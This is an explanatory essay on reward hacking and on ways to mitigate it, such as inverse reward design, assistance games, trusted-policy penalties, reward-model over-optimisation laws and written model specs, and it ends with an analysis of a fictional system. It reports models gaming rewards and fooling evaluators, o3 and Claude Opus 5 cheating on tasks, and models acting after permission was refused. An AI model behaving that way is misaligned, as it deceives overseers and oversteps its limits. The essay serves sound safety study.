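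For example, a designer tests a flood planner in districts without hospitals and rewards it only for draining the streets. In a real flood, the planner could gain 2 points under this reward by diverting a hospital's electricity to the pumps. But the designer might have written the same reward whether the true penalty for cutting off a hospital was 0, 1 or 100 points, because the test districts had no hospitals. If the three penalties are equally probable, diverting the electricity has an expected net loss of about 32 points. The planner therefore leaves the hospital alone, although the designer never mentioned hospitals.

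*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in the original experiments, and that the system can ask the user about the situations it is least sure of. The main weakness is that the method assumes the designer's stated reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the training environment, an assumption *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states formally. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method gives no protection if the reward was already wrong there. In the boat race, an agent using the method would have taken its endless circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

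The agent also needs to consider the right set of possible rewards. If none of the rewards it considers includes hospitals, it can't be uncertain about how much hospitals matter. A disaster poses the opposite problem, too much uncertainty. So much is unfamiliar that a cautious planner might avoid every useful action.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant share a reward function. The assistant starts out uncertain about the reward and keeps learning about it from the human's actions as it works.

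This can give the assistant a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. Acting at once is worth 4.5 points on average. If a person can recognise the bad case and veto it, asking is worth 9.5, so the assistant should ask unless the delay loses more than 5 points, as an hour's delay in an emergency easily could. If the assistant is 99.9% sure the plan is good, asking is worth only 0.1 points more than acting, so an assistant that is confident but mistaken will seldom ask.

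*AssistanceZero* uses a building game like Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. Picking out one of them takes only about 1,300 bits, compared with 2.3 million in the invented example based on Marklund and colleagues' bound. An assistant also needs some account of how people's actions reflect their goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs show that it cannot get one from behaviour and simplicity alone.

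### Staying near trusted behaviour

A proxy often fails because optimisation leads to situations in which it no longer tracks the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise an agent for moving away from a base policy that people already trust. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, when the agent follows the base policy. They then prove this bound:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

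Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions. It is 0 if the mix stays the same, and 1 if the new policy stops doing half of what the base policy did and does the other half twice as often.

If χ² is 1 and the proxy improves by 0.9, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. With a correlation of 0.3, the bound is −0.18, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. The proof also requires that the agent do only things the base policy sometimes does. In some cases, the best the method can do is avoid harm.

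Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the model's choice of outputs. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, this is equivalent to penalising changes in the whole mix of situations and actions. The two penalties differ for an agent whose actions affect what happens next, because small changes can add up, as they did in the diabetic patient's insulin doses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices alone cannot in general guarantee an improvement. Their penalty also covers the situations the agent reaches, which they estimate by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

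The table gives the median true reward with the best version of the χ² penalty. The last column shows how far the penalty closed the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Trusted policy | With penalty | Trained on true reward | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,150 | −930 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −10.7 | −2.7 | 16% |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −47,600 | −43,400 | 86% |

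In the pandemic task, training on the proxy without a penalty had given −29.6, so the method prevented a serious failure. But it improved only slightly on the trusted policy, presumably because much better policies differed too much from the lockdown strategies that the trusted policy imitated. Penalising action choices alone gave almost no improvement.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a real designer could not observe. *MONA* similarly notes that the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer cannot detect reward hacking.

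*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the agent against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It found that agents trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some situations that the trusted policy never visited, because the second network had too little training. Its own agents did better than these in the worst case and about as well on the true reward.

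However, the designer still has to choose a value for the correlation and has no principled way to do so. One version of the method also assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its advantage shrank when the worst-case test included features missing from the proxy, such as the political damage from lockdowns. Protecting against wrong weights therefore helps much less when the objective omits something.

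### Learning from human judgements

A reward model trained on human judgements is still a proxy, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too hard against one. Measuring this accurately would have required a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its choices. As they optimised further against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

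*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and falls back to zero when d is about 28. Whatever the values, the whole gain has gone once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

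The 2024 paper studied methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found much the same curve, so removing the separate reward model does not remove over-optimisation. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

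√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm.

The proof relies on the fact that comparisons provide no evidence that an answer left out of them is better than average. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. When Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

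The law covers comparisons chosen in advance, but not new judgements collected as the model changes. The endless volleys in Pong suggest that these new judgements are more useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists updating the evaluator in this way as one of three main types of remedy, along with richer reward signals and limits on how far the model can drift.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared eight fixes for reward hacking in a small language model. Under ordinary training, the model's proxy score kept rising while judges preferred its answers less and less often, and five of the fixes failed to prevent this. The most successful fix, which the paper proposed, makes the reward rise quickly at first and then level off, so the model gains little from an extreme score. The test covered only one pass through the training data.

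Laidlaw and colleagues also tried their penalty on a language model. Training without a penalty cut the "true" score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and training with theirs raised it to 16.9. The "true" score came from a larger reward model, which they did not train on directly because they found that it, too, could be hacked. All the experiments that use a gold model share this limitation. They show how a proxy departs from a better evaluator, but not what happens when the better evaluator is fooled, as people were by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

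### Objectives in ordinary language

AI companies now also write down in ordinary language how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the reasons for its guidance and relies on the model's judgement. It ranks support for human oversight above helpfulness.

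Such a document can cover cases that nobody foresaw. A model that has read "consider everyone your action affects" needs no separate entry for hospitals. But the sentence doesn't specify how much each person's interests should count, so the model has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and nobody can calculate its answer in advance.

A written text does not remove the proxy either, because developers need people or other models to judge how well answers follow it, and the model being trained can learn to satisfy those judges instead of following the text. Wording can still matter in training. In some experiments, giving models permission to hack the reward limited the spread of bad behaviour.

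Tests of whether models follow plain instructions have had mixed results. Strict wording nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory programming puzzles but not o3's, and some models in the fictional catastrophes acted after a superior had refused permission. Those tests used short, clear rules. Even measuring compliance is harder with a long document that calls for judgement, because two careful readers may disagree about what it requires.

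### The dispute over understanding

The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that language models weaken the old argument that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality. He recalls that around 2015 many people thought it would be hard to build a general AI that followed human values. By the time of GPT-4, models largely followed instructions as people meant them. Nobody has to give a language model a formula for rescuing someone from a fire, because its responses already take into account that the person should come out alive.

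Yudkowsky and others reply that they never expected a highly capable machine to misunderstand people, and that the difficulty was always making it act on what it understood. Barnett answers that this misses his point, because the models do act on what they understand. He says they carry out the intended instructions, let people shut them down, and do not pursue long-term goals unless somebody trains them to. He concludes only that people should now think the problem easier than they used to, not that it is solved.

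A stronger objection is that both sides would expect a weak system to behave well. One critic cited Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the machine is weak, it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary way. Once it is capable enough, it may find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. The critic added that the language models of the time were barely agents. Barnett expected them to become much more agentic within a few years and to remain about as easy to correct.

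Language models have since become capable agents, and the evidence supports part of each position. Barnett is right that designers no longer have to turn every human concern into a formula, which was a large part of the difficulty in the wish stories. But o3 and Claude Opus 5 sometimes cheated in ways they could recognise as unwanted, which is good evidence that understanding what people want is not enough to make a model safe. These were mostly shortcuts on set tasks, so they are weak evidence that a more capable model would turn against people.

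### What would have stopped Node 1211

A machine that treated its training as evidence of its intended goal would have had the best chance of catching 1211's fault, provided that protecting harmless things was among the goals it considered. It could have noticed that its work on files fitted both that goal and a preference for simplicity, and asked which one the consortium meant. The planners expected to wait at least a week before setting off the bomb, so they could have spared a day to answer. A quantiliser that chose among plans drafted by human experts would rarely, if ever, have flown the microbe ashore, and staying close to the experts' usual behaviour would have had much the same effect. Neither method would have corrected the preference for simplicity, and both would have been less useful if the crisis had required a plan that no expert would draft. A side-effect penalty would have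 weighed heavily against ending most life on Earth. But it would also have discouraged destroying the vents, which is irreversible too, and a long delay would have given the microbe more chances to escape. Rating 1211's performance alone would have missed the fault, because its work looked right until very late. A written instruction to protect human welfare would have done no better, since 1211 did not know what its labels meant.
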